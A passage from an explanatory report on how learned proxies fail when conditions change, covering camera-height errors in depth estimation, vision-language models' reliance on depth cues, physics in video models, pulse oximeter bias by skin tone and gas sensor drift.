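They offer a theorem to explain this trend. Let y be the number of pixels between the horizon and the car's contact point at the old height. After the camera rises by ΔH, the contact point moves down by fΔH/Z pixels, and the formula with the new height gives

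$$\hat Z = \frac{H+\Delta H}{\dfrac{y}{f}+\dfrac{\Delta H}{Z}}$$

The proof then drops the term ΔH/Z because the camera moves by much less than its distance to the car. This leaves an estimate that is too long by fΔH/y.

In the example, the full formula gives 2.26/(0.075 + 0.038), which is exactly 20 metres. This step drops the second term in the denominator, which gives 2.26/0.075, or about 30 metres. The dropped term is small, but it is half the size of the term next to it. In general, if the contact point is exact, y/f equals H/Z, the denominator becomes (H + ΔH)/Z, and the estimate equals Z whatever the change in height. The theorem's predicted error of 10 metres therefore comes entirely from the approximation.

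Something else must cause the overestimate that Kumar and colleagues observed. A likely cause is the detector's prediction of the contact point. The detector starts from the centre of the car's box, moves down by half the box's height in the image, and adds a correction that it learned at the old camera height.

Very small errors in the predicted contact point would be enough to produce these distance errors. For a car at 20 metres, the higher camera's overestimate of 0.55 metres would require a predicted point about 2 pixels too high in the image, and the lower camera's underestimate of 0.80 metres would require one about 1 pixel too low. In both cases the predicted point would lie slightly nearer to its position in training, 54 pixels below the horizon. This fits the direction of the error at both heights, but confirming it would require comparing predicted and true contact points. If this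 explanation is right, the formula had the correct camera height, and the errors came from a shift in a learned proxy inside it.

### Averaging two estimates with opposite errors

When the camera moves, the ordinary depth estimate and the ground-based one err in opposite directions, so Kumar and colleagues' detector makes both and takes their simple average. This reduces the mean depth error to within 0.1 metres at both extreme heights. The score rises from 9.5% to 19.5% at the lower height and from 7.2% to 27.3% at the higher one, and changes little at the training height.

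These relative gains are large, but the scores remain far below the 71.0% and 62.3% achieved by detectors trained at those heights. Averaging cancels the opposite biases of the two estimates but does less to reduce their scatter. It also requires the biases to be about equal in size, and Kumar and colleagues note that the biases do not fully cancel for distant objects.

They also let the detector learn how much weight to give each estimate. This version scored slightly higher than fixed equal weights at the training height, 56.5% against 55.7%, but only 8.3% and 9.5% at the other two heights. The ordinary estimate is much better at the training height, so training favours it, and the resulting weights are wrong once the camera moves. The two-cue example in the previous section failed for the same reason. Fixed equal weights did better at the other two heights because the training data could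 not change them.

The method requires the focal length, the camera's height and its orientation relative to the road. Simply adding such information to the network's input did not work. Kumar and colleagues tried Plücker embeddings, which describe the line of sight behind every pixel, but the scores stayed at 8.4% and 10.1%. All the training images came from one height, so the network probably could not learn what a different height would mean.

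Another alternative is to warp each new image to look as if the old camera had taken it, which requires assuming that everything in view is at the same distance. Even with the best distance, this reached only 10.8% and 12.3%. For the higher camera in the example, the right shift is 27 pixels for a car at 20 metres but 11 for one at 50 metres, so no single warp suits both.

Evidence from real cameras is weaker. Kumar and colleagues trained a detector on nuScenes and tested it on CODa, a data set from a campus robot with its camera 0.75 metres above the ground. Averaging raised the score for cars from 0.02% to 0.30%, even though this test required only 50% overlap. A detector trained on CODa itself reached 28.6%. The two data sets also differ in their streets, cameras and traffic, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of height, but correcting for height closed little of the gap.

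### Weighting each cue by its uncertainty

A more thorough approach keeps the camera's height and tilt out of what the network learns. Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024), in *GVDepth*, train a network to predict, for each pixel, the image row of the ground point directly beneath whatever that pixel shows. A fixed formula then turns the row into a distance. For a camera tilted down by an angle δ, with the ground point p pixels below the centre of the image, their formula amounts to

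$$Z = \frac{f\,H}{p\cos\delta + f\sin\delta}$$

With the one-degree tilt from the example, p is 41.4 and f sin δ is 12.6, so the formula gives 20 metres instead of 26. When the camera changes, someone enters the new values, and the network stays the same. Because each version of the network trains on images from a single camera setup, Koledić and colleagues randomly crop and resize the images to imitate other cameras.

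The network also makes a second estimate, meant to use object size, which it corrects only for focal length. It predicts an uncertainty for each estimate and gives the less certain one less weight. If size gives 22 metres with an uncertainty of 1 and position gives 18 metres with an uncertainty of 3, the weights are three quarters and one quarter and the result is 21 metres. In one test image, the network assigned a high uncertainty to the position cue for a car with no visible contact point, the kind of case MonoDepth had difficulty with.

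The tests used five real driving data sets, with cameras from 1.46 to 2.15 metres above the road. Waymo's camera is the highest, so models trained on other data sets and tested on Waymo show the effect of a change in height most clearly. The figures below are average errors as a percentage of the true distance.

| Training data (camera height) | Ordinary network | Corrected for focal length only | Position formula only | Both, weighted |
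|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (1.66 m) | 31.6% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.3% |
| DrivingStereo (1.74 m) | 20.2% | 16.6% | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| Argoverse (1.68 m) | 34.4% | 21.1% | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| DDAD (1.46 m) | 26.6% | 21.9% | 15.5% | 16.6% |

In every row, the position formula cuts the error by 29 or 30 percent compared with correcting the focal length alone. That consistency is good evidence that accounting for the camera's height and tilt helps when the camera is higher. Weighting in the second cue improved on the position formula in only one of the four cases, but it helped more in other tests. With training on DDAD and testing on KITTI, for example, it reduced the error from 22.2% to 12.3%.

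Much of the improvement over an ordinary network has little to do with height. The KITTI and Argoverse cameras differ in height by less than 2 centimetres, yet an ordinary network trained on KITTI has an error of 46.3% on Argoverse. Correcting for focal length alone reduces this to 10.5%, and the weighted version's error is almost the same. On new KITTI images, the ordinary network's error is 6.0% and the weighted version's is 5.7%, so a test in the training environment would barely have distinguished them.

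Koledić and colleagues also compared their learned weights with plain averaging. For models trained on DrivingStereo, the learned weights lowered the error from 8.2% to 7.0% on KITTI and from 14.0% to 12.2% on Waymo. In Kumar and colleagues' detector, learned weights did worse than equal ones. One difference is that Koledić and colleagues' weights vary from pixel to pixel, and random crops and resizes exposed their network to more than one camera geometry during training.

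The method needs the focal length, the image centre, and the camera's height and tilt, and errors in these values directly cause errors in the distances. When Koledić and colleagues added random errors to the height and tilt, the weighted version lost some accuracy, but less than the position formula alone. The network estimates its uncertainty from the image, so the estimate doesn't account for a wrongly entered height.

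Good values for the camera's height and tilt were also hard to obtain. KITTI and DrivingStereo do not report them, and the official values for DDAD did not match its depth measurements. Koledić and colleagues therefore estimated them by fitting a plane to measured depths of the road within 20 metres. The network was not trained on distances from the new data set, but for these three data sets the calibration relied on reference measurements from the new camera.

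### Estimating the camera's position from the image

A drone's height and tilt change constantly, and the instruments that measure them can fail. *DAPM* (Ling, Diao and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the network estimate the camera's height, two tilt angles and field of view from the image. It uses these estimates to calculate how far away the ground would be at each pixel if it were perfectly flat, and feeds the resulting map into the layers that estimate depth. The network can override the map where there are buildings or hills.

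Training requires the true camera position for every image, but the trained system needs only the image. The network's estimates are too poor to be useful early in training, so Ling and colleagues calculate the ground map from a blend of true and estimated values, then increase the share of estimates until they replace the true values.

On simulated drone images taken from 10 to 100 metres up, the average relative error was 27.4% for a version that estimated only depth and 25.2% for the full system. A version that estimated both depth and the camera's position but did not use the ground map had an error of about 39%, so estimating position helped only when geometry connected it to depth.

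The training and test images came from the same simulated data set, with the same wide range of camera heights and angles. The result therefore shows that one network can handle camera movement within the range it was trained on, but not whether it can do so outside that range. The estimates would also be too rough to use in the position formula for the car in the earlier example. Half of the tilt estimates were wrong by more than 2.36 degrees, and an uncorrected downward tilt of that size would make a car 20 metres away appear to be about 44 metres away. A network for road cameras would only need to handle a much narrower range of angles and might estimate them better.

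Camera height is harder to recover than tilt. If a scene were twice as large and the camera twice as high, the image would be identical. A network that estimates height from a single image must therefore rely on the familiar sizes of things such as cars and buildings, and its estimate will be wrong wherever those sizes differ from the ones in its training data.

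## Do vision-language and video models judge quantities from the scene or from cues in the image?

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Many of the models that researchers have tested do not combine several cues to distance and discount one that conflicts with the rest. One might expect them to, because they learn from varied pictures in which no single cue works everywhere, whereas the networks that van Dijk and de Croon found to rely on vertical position had learned from road images alone.

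The most direct test is in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, where Zhengtao Zou and Pekka Marttinen asked eleven models which of two objects in an image was closer to the camera. They rendered some of the images, each showing two simple shapes in a room with a checkerboard floor. The shapes were 2.5 to 7 metres from the camera and at least a metre apart in depth. In 500 consistent scenes, the closer object looked larger and sat lower in the image. In 500 size-conflict scenes, the closer object looked smaller, and both objects sat at the same height in the image. In 500 vertical-conflict scenes, the closer object sat higher, and both objects took up the same area of the image.

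Many of the shapes have to float for these combinations to occur. The rule that lower in the image means closer works for objects standing on the ground, so it doesn't apply to the floating shapes. The floor, walls, lighting and a haze that depends on distance still provide valid information about depth.

Zou and Marttinen also selected 305 consistent pairs of objects, 209 size conflicts and 144 vertical conflicts from SUN RGB-D, a collection of indoor photographs with depth-sensor measurements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

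| Model | Rendered: consistent | Rendered: size conflict | Rendered: vertical conflict | Photos: consistent | Photos: size conflict | Photos: vertical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2 | 34.6 | 45.0 | 89.2 | 75.6 | 69.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 86.2 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98.4 | 43.2 | 34.0 | 85.2 | 60.3 | 39.6 |

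LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B was right in only 7.4% of the rendered vertical conflicts. In the rest, it chose the lower, more distant object as the closer one. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy of 42.8% is harder to interpret. Random guessing would score about 50%, but so would a model influenced equally by depth and the misleading cue. The second explanation fits better, because when Zou and Marttinen kept the depths fixed and moved the more distant object down the image, the models became steadily more likely to call it the closer one.

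Larger models also had this problem. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter version under vertical conflict (45.0% versus 34.8%) but less accurate under size conflict (34.6% versus 54.8%). SpaceThinker, a small model with extra training in spatial reasoning, scored 51.8% under vertical conflict and 32.4% under size conflict.

The drops were smaller on photographs, where naturally occurring conflicts are less extreme. In Zou and Marttinen's pool of photographs, size was a less valid cue than vertical position. The larger object was closer in 58.1% of the pairs with a clear difference in apparent size, compared with the 76.3% given earlier for the lower object. Vertical conflict also reduced accuracy more than size conflict did in eight of the eleven models. Most of the models therefore ranked the two cues in order of validity, which was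 Brunswik's standard for a well-adjusted organism. This doesn't show that the models learned the ranking from such frequencies, because the counts come from indoor test photographs, not the models' training data.

### Information that a model has but does not use

A wrong answer could mean that the model never extracted the depth order from the image, or that it did and the answer followed something else. To separate these possibilities, Zou and Marttinen fitted linear probes to the models' internal activations. They averaged the activations at the image patches covering each object, which gave one list of numbers for object A (c_A) and one for object B (c_B). They then looked for a direction v in which the difference between the two lists indicated which object was closer:

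$$z = v\cdot(c_A - c_B)$$

z is positive when A is closer and negative when B is closer. They fitted v on separate scenes in which the closer object was larger as often as smaller, and higher as often as lower, so that neither size nor vertical position alone could help the probe.

On the rendered vertical conflicts, this readout from Qwen3-VL-8B was correct in 99.0% of cases, while the model's answers were correct in 42.8%. So in at least 56% of the scenes, the readout recovered the correct order from inside the model, but the model's answer was wrong. On photographs with a vertical conflict, the readout was correct in 82.6% of cases and the answers in 75.0%.

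Zou and Marttinen tested whether the probe used the image or only learned patterns such as cups usually being closer than sofas. When they replaced each photograph with a plain grey image but kept the objects' positions, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3%. The probe was also as accurate on combinations of object types absent from its training as it was overall. It clearly uses information in the image beyond size and height, but that information could be another cue, such as the haze in the rendered scenes, because none of the controls rules out every alternative.

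A probe can also succeed for a trivial reason. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) found that they could easily read from Qwen3-VL-8B's activations whether a pictured tower of blocks was stable, although the model's own judgments were much less accurate. They suspect that a small set of pixels along the middle of the image was enough to determine stability. If so, the probe's success shows only that the activations preserve those pixels, not that the model understands stability.

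The same caution applies to the broadest survey of cues inside vision models. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, probed 20 models for six cues that people use to judge depth, with a separate task for each:

| Cue | What the probe had to work out |
|---|---|
| Elevation | where the horizon lies |
| Light and shadow | which shadow belongs to which object |
| Occlusion | whether something partly hides an object |
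| Perspective | where parallel lines converge |
| Size | which of two objects is larger in reality |
| Texture gradient | which part of a textured surface is closer |

Two of the six cues, the horizon and an object's true size, also appear in the distance formulas for road images. DepthAnythingv2, a network built to estimate depth, had the best average score, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, had the worst. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion were among the top five, although neither was trained on depth. No model did consistently well across the cues. Models trained on single images were relatively weak on texture gradient, while the three trained on several views of the same scene all ranked in the top four for it.

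Models that scored well on the cues tended to support better depth estimates. This correlation doesn't show that the estimates depend on the cues, because a generally better model could do well at both. Danier and colleagues tested this more directly by training DINOv2 on the six tasks. With the new features alone, the share of image points with roughly correct depth in indoor scenes fell from 87.8% to 87.1%. It rose to 88.5% when they combined the new features with the original ones. That is weak evidence that learning the cues improves depth estimates.

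Zou and Marttinen tested whether the model's answers depend on the depth signal by strengthening whatever depth order the probe had found. If z was positive, they added a multiple of v to the activations for object A and subtracted it from those for object B. If z was negative, they did the reverse. The sign of z came from the model's own activations, so the method never used the true answer for the image being tested. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

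| Model | Rendered: size conflict | Rendered: vertical conflict | Photos: size conflict | Photos: vertical conflict | Photos: consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +40.6 | +28.6 | +1.4 | +5.6 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +50.4 | +39.4 | +0.5 | +8.3 | −3.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | +41.6 | +39.6 | +12.0 | +15.3 | −1.0 |
| InternVL3-38B | +5.8 | +8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +8.6 | +3.6 | −7.7 | −1.4 | −6.8 |
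| Gemma-4-31B | +20.8 | +10.2 | −6.7 | −5.6 | −8.9 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, pushing the activations in random directions had almost no effect, and reversing the push moved the answers the other way. Telling the model to ignore the two cues lowered its accuracy in both kinds of conflict. Supplying a computed depth map raised the score under vertical conflict to 51.8%, far below the 71.4% reached by the intervention. The depth direction therefore influences the model's answers. However, the push on the rendered scenes was as large as the average activation, so it shows how the model responds to a greatly amplified signal. Without the push, its answers on rendered scenes varied only weakly with z.

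Strengthening a signal that a probe can read from a model does not always improve the model's answers. The probe on Gemma-4-12B was right on 83% of the photographs with conflicts, yet strengthening the signal made the answers worse. Most of the new errors on consistent photographs came in cases where the probe had correctly identified the closer object, so a push in the wrong direction cannot explain them. Even the Qwen models did not improve on every test. On CV-Bench, an existing benchmark, the method lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on depth questions from 95.7% to 93.5%.

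A model can contain enough information to order two objects correctly and still give a wrong estimate whenever the relationship between a cue and the quantity changes. A successful probe therefore does not guarantee that the answers users rely on will be accurate in a new environment.

### Estimates in metres per second and kilograms

Estimating a speed or a length from video requires converting pixels to metres, whereas choosing the closer object requires no units. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models one real-world quantity for each video and asked them to estimate another. For example, if the prompt gives a ball's width as 0.2 metres and the ball is 40 pixels wide, each pixel represents 5 millimetres, so a speed of 300 pixels per second is 1.5 metres per second.

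Each answer's score is the share of ten tolerances it meets, from an error of less than 90% down to less than 5%. An answer that is 15% off meets eight of the ten and scores 80%. Across 3,355 questions on size, speed and acceleration, ChatGPT-5.1 averaged 53.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.6% and the best open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-32B, 46.0%. People judging by eye averaged 55.6% on a smaller set of questions.

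To find out what these estimates depend on, Li, Xiang and colleagues altered the inputs for 161 of the questions. They first removed the video and left only the text. Then they restored the video and multiplied the number in the prompt by factors from 0.001 to 700. For example, if the prompt gave the ball's width as 20 metres, the correct speed would become 150 metres per second.

| Model | Video and true figure | No video | Video and altered figure |
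|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1% | 39.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9% | 46.1% | 29.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5% | 44.3% | 31.6% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2% | 50.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1% | 37.2% | 34.0% |

Li, Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recall typical sizes and speeds and hardly measure anything. Tests without the video support part of this conclusion, since a model could still earn most of its usual score and ChatGPT-5 scored higher. But ChatGPT-5.1 lost about 30% of its score without the video, so it did get some information from the images.

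The altered figures are also weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. A model that kept giving the original correct answer would score only about 1%, because it would meet just one of the ten tolerances for only one of the ten factors. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about half of its usual score and Qwen3-VL-32B about two thirds, so both must often have used the new figure. (Li, Xiang and colleagues put the loss at 80% for most models, which does not match their own table.) A ball 20 metres wide is also so implausible that it would be reasonable to treat the figure as a mistake. The test still matters for measurement, because appearance can be a misleading guide to size in real scenes too. A toy car filmed from close up looks like a real car, so an estimate based on the usual size of cars would be far too large.

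The same reliance on typical sizes appears in estimates of mass. In *PhysQuantAgent*, Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) recorded about 300 videos of household objects with a median mass of 80 grams and asked models to estimate each object's mass. One model assumed a standard length for kitchen tongs, guessed their volume from it and multiplied by the density of nylon or silicone. This method works well for ordinary tongs but poorly for an unusually small or hollow pair.

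Yokomizo and colleagues scored each mass estimate by dividing the smaller of the true and estimated masses by the larger, so a perfect estimate scores 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.778, which is the score for estimating a 100-gram object at about 78 or 129 grams. Marking measured lengths on the objects in the images raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average to 0.789 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.721 to 0.754.

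These gains fit Yokomizo and colleagues' view that models rely on superficial cues when the scale is missing. However, drawing a box around the object, which adds no measurement, helped Gemini 3.1 Pro more, raising its score to 0.806. Some of the original error may therefore have come from uncertainty about which object to weigh. The study did not test cases where familiar size and true size conflicted, so it doesn't show how much the models relied on either. The added lengths could also make the computed size of transparent objects wrong. They came from a lidar sensor, whose light can pass through glass and make the object appear too far away.

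### Physics learned from examples

A model that has learned a physical rule, and not just the cases in its training data, should be able to apply that rule to new cases. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested whether practice helps models learn such rules. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to state how far to shift a misplaced block to bring it to the centre of a tower. One version learned by trial and error, with higher rewards for better placements, and the other learned from examples of the correct answer. With the camera angle and block size fixed, both versions scored at least 19.99 out of 20.

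The skill hardly transferred. Models trained to move a block that sat off-centre on top of the tower scored slightly below zero when the block stood on the floor beside the tower and needed a larger shift, whichever training method was used. There was some transfer to judging whether a tower is stable, which depends on the same offset of the top block. Models trained to move the top block judged stability correctly in at least 62.4% of cases, against 50% for guessing. (For the version trained by trial and error, the paper gives 78.8% in a table and 62.4% in the text.) On photographs of real block towers, no version did better than 60%, which is below the human average.

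Training on the block-moving task did help the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B learn to judge stability in fewer steps. But trial and error gave no clear advantage over copying correct answers, and letting the model see the results of earlier moves did not help it generalise either.

Video generators make it easier to see whether a model has learned general rules or particular cases, because their errors are visible in the output. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained small generators from scratch on simulated videos of simple moving shapes. Given three frames of a ball moving at constant speed, the model had to continue the video. Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, a model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error of the measuring method itself. Outside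 that range, its error was 0.427. Using more data or larger models did not reliably reduce this error.

The generators seemed to copy the closest training example. When the training videos showed fast balls moving both left and right, a slow ball could reverse direction for no physical reason. Kang and colleagues then tested which attributes mattered most in matching a new object to training examples. A model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball within a few frames. In pairwise comparisons, colour took priority over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape. Colour has no effect on how an object moves, so this order is unhelpful for predicting motion.

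Kang and colleagues found that scale helped in one kind of new case, where the test combined familiar objects in unfamiliar groups. Training on more videos and more combinations cut the share of physically implausible results from 67% to 10%. Their models had at most 456 million parameters and were trained only on simple simulations, so the results are a poor guide to later, far larger generators.

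The later generators still seem to have a related problem. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that they capture regularities associated with physical behaviour, such as objects falling, without enforcing the laws behind them. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) adds that their videos are hard to interpret, since an apple may fall only because the text prompt mentioned the fall.

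In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten video generators a starting image and a prompt that stated the gravity, friction or initial speed. To estimate the gravity in each resulting video, they ran the same scene in a physics simulator at many settings and chose the setting whose motion best matched the video. On correctly simulated videos, this method's error was only 3.6%.

The gravity in the generated videos had almost no relation to the gravity in the prompt. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.13 to 0.16 across the ten models, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error of the ten, but when a prompt asked for the Moon's gravity (about 1.6 m/s²), it produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s², slightly more than the Earth's 9.8 m/s².

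Nearly all real footage comes from places with the same gravity, so a generator can learn how fast things fall without learning that the rate can vary. Kumar and colleagues' detector had a similar problem with camera height, which was constant in its training images. The models may also fail to connect a number in the prompt with the motion it describes, which would be a problem with language as well as physics. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that further training on simulated videos with varied conditions lowered the errors, even for types of interaction those videos did not include.

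Common measures of video quality would not have revealed the problem. A video that repeated the starting image scored better than every generator on three measures of similarity to the correct video. PhysRVG had the best scores of the ten generators on two of those measures, but the objects in its videos barely moved and it had the largest gravity error.

### Do the results cover the strongest models?

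None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

| Study | What the models had to estimate or produce | Most advanced models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and Marttinen | which object is closer | Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3-38B, Gemma-4-31B |
| Danier and colleagues | six depth cues | DepthAnythingv2, DINOv2, Stable Diffusion |
| Li, Xiang and colleagues | size, speed, acceleration | ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 |
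| Yokomizo and colleagues | mass | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Schulze Buschoff and colleagues | block positions, stability | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| Kang and colleagues | motion of simple shapes | their own small generators |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | motion under stated conditions | MiniMax-H3, Wan2.2, Cosmos3-Nano |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most recent large commercial model among them, and its test did not include conflicting cues. Probes and interventions require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers generally have only for open-weight models. The conflict test needs only images and the model's answers, so researchers could run it on any model that accepts images.

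High scores on ordinary benchmarks cannot replace that test. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 95.5% of the depth questions in CV-Bench correctly, but only 45.0% in rendered scenes where the closer object was higher in the image.

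## How do other learned measurements fare when people, places or instruments change?

A learned proxy can be a curve with three fitted numbers that turns a cue into an estimate, with no neural network or photograph involved. Pulse oximeters, cheap gas sensors, infrared milk analysers and satellite estimates of cyclone winds all depend on a fitted relation of this kind.

### Blood oxygen and skin tone

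A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. It sends red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, which briefly dims the light that gets through. The device divides the size of each dip, ΔT, by the average transmitted light, T, and compares the two colours:

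$$R = \frac{\Delta T_{red}/T_{red}}{\Delta T_{IR}/T_{IR}}$$

When the blood carries less oxygen, the red dips are deeper and R is higher. Dividing by the average should remove the effect of skin, since skin doesn't pulse. If the skin blocks half of the red light, the dip and the average both halve, and R stays the same.

To convert R into a percentage, engineers fit a curve to readings from volunteers. *The Effect of Optical Crosstalk on Accuracy of Reflectance-Type Pulse Oximeter*, for example, fitted the formula α + βR + γR² to readings from ten volunteers, three of whom had dark skin, using another pulse oximeter as the reference. Any error in that device would therefore have carried over to the curve, and a test against the same device could not have revealed it.

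Skin tone can still affect R if the red light contains more than one wavelength. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* attributes the bias to this and to the calibration procedure that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires. In an invented example, each heartbeat dims half of the red light by 3% and the other half, which has a slightly longer wavelength, by 2%, so the overall dip is 2.5%. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs more of the shorter wavelength. If it lets through 40% of the shorter wavelength and 60% of the longer one, the overall dip becomes (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2)/(0.4 + 0.6) = 2.4%. If the infrared dip is 2.5% in both cases, R falls from 1 to 0.96. On a curve of 110 − 25R, the reading rises from 85% to 86%, although the blood is the same.

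Clinical studies have found that pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with more melanin, but the experimental evidence on the cause is mixed. *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions* found that moderate and dark skin shift the calibration curve away from the one for light skin. In live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment weakened the response of red-light absorption to changes in oxygen. But in *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones*, the devices' red-to-infrared ratio cancelled the effect of a filter that imitated melanin. When very little light got through, the devices gave no reading rather than one that was too high. The bench study warns against reading too much into these results because they don't match the clinical findings.

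By 2005, researchers had reported that pulse oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation in healthy dark-skinned volunteers. The problem became much better known in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples from intensive-care patients. They found that oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, according to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* reports that the study included 10,000 patients and counted a miss when true saturation was below 88% but the oximeter read above 92%. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* later found more missed cases among Black patients on general wards in US veterans' hospitals.

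*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* objects that Sjoding and colleagues pooled devices from several manufacturers, so their result may not apply to each device. Race is also a poor measure of skin tone. In another study it describes, the average overestimate at true saturations of 85–89% was 5.8% in Asian patients, 3.9% in Black patients and 2.4% in White patients, an order that skin tone alone doesn't easily explain. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* scored skin colour directly at one hospital and found no clinically significant difference between skin tones. However, it used only one type of oximeter, and 90% of its measurements came from patients in the lighter categories.

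*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the studies that measured skin tone with an instrument. The researchers tested five fingertip devices that England's National Health Service had supplied for home use during the covid-19 pandemic. They measured the skin of 903 intensive-care patients with a spectrophotometer, which records reflected light, and compared 11,018 oximeter readings with arterial blood samples. At the same true oxygen saturation, readings were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a patient with typical dark skin than for one with typical light skin.

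Even that small difference matters because the home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. A patient whose true saturation was 92% or lower could get a reading above 94% and so not seek help. Depending on the device, readings were this high in 1.2% to 26.9% of such cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin.

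A small shift can have such a large effect because many readings lie close to the threshold. Suppose that, at a true saturation of 92%, a device's readings follow a bell curve with an average of 93% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 25% of the readings exceed 94%, but if the average rises by 1.5 points, about 63% do.

This shift can leave the average error unchanged. All five devices read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. Suppose a device reads 1 point too high at 90% and 2 points too low at 98% on light skin. If dark skin adds 1 point to each reading, the device reads 2 points too high at 90% and 1 point too low at 98%. The mean absolute error is 1.5 points for both skin tones, but the error at 90%, where it could delay treatment, has doubled. Martin and colleagues likewise found no consistent relation between skin tone and overall accuracy. They reject the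 simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin, because the devices gave fewer false alarms on darker skin but missed more cases.

Their patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can increase the bias, so the figures may not apply exactly to people at home. They also tested only inexpensive devices. A similar problem may affect the diagnosis of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops. HealthDay's *Pulse Oximetry-Based Scoring May Miss Sleep Apnea Events in Black Patients* (2026) describes a study of two groups of participants in which the share of breathing events that came with an oxygen drop of at least 4 percent was about a fifth lower in Black participants than in White ones. A measure that used heart rate found similar numbers of events in Black and White participants. The weaker response seen in the pigs would make each drop look smaller, whereas a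 constant error would cancel when one reading is subtracted from another. The drops may also have been smaller in reality.

Regulators have been slow to change how manufacturers test oximeters. According to Martin and colleagues, the current international standard requires readings from only ten people, does not address skin tone and relies on a single measure of overall error. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that recommends at least 150 participants with a range of skin tones. The draft also limits how much the bias may vary with skin tone, but Martin and colleagues consider the limits too loose, because a device could pass with a variation close to the largest they found.

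As of early October 2026, FDA had not finalized its draft guidance on pulse oximeters. The final version will replace guidance from 2013, according to the agency's web page *Pulse Oximeters*. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters only among documents still under construction. For fiscal 2027, the agency moved the guidance up to its second tier of priorities, which it will publish if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

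### Gas sensors that move or age

The relation between a cheap gas sensor's electrical signal and the concentration of the gas can change while the sensor is in use. The signal usually also depends on temperature, humidity and other gases. Engineers place the sensor beside a reference station and fit a formula that converts the signal into a concentration. The formula can then fail because the sensor moves to a place with different air or because it ages.

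As a sensor ages, its readings can become too high or too low. Suppose a new ozone sensor produces 2 millivolts for each part per billion (ppb) of ozone, so the formula divides the signal by two. If age reduces the response to 1.5 millivolts per ppb, the sensor reads 30 ppb when the true value is 40, and 60 when it is 80. If the response stays the same but the signal at zero ozone drifts up by 10 millivolts, every reading is 5 ppb too high. With both faults, the sensor is right at 20 ppb but reads 15 ppb too low at 80. A check on a day with little ozone could therefore miss a large error at higher levels.

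*Low-Cost Sensor Calibration for Indoor Air Quality Monitoring* (2026) tested calibration methods on six months of measurements from several indoor locations. Performance in its long-term test fell by between 24.6% and 57.2%, and the study concludes that a fixed calibration cannot eliminate drift. These percentages don't show the direction of the errors or their size in units of concentration. The methods also ranked differently depending on whether the test involved a new location, a later period, unusual events or fewer reference measurements. A method that works well after a sensor is moved may therefore not be the best one as the sensor ages.

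Moving a sensor doesn't always spoil its calibration. In *Reliable data from low cost ozone sensors in a hierarchical network* (2019), researchers calibrated a sensor at a regulatory station, moved it next to another low-cost sensor at a different site, then returned it to the station for a second check. They did this for three sites. The travelling sensor stayed calibrated after the move, and its readings agreed with those of the local sensors to within 10 ppb.

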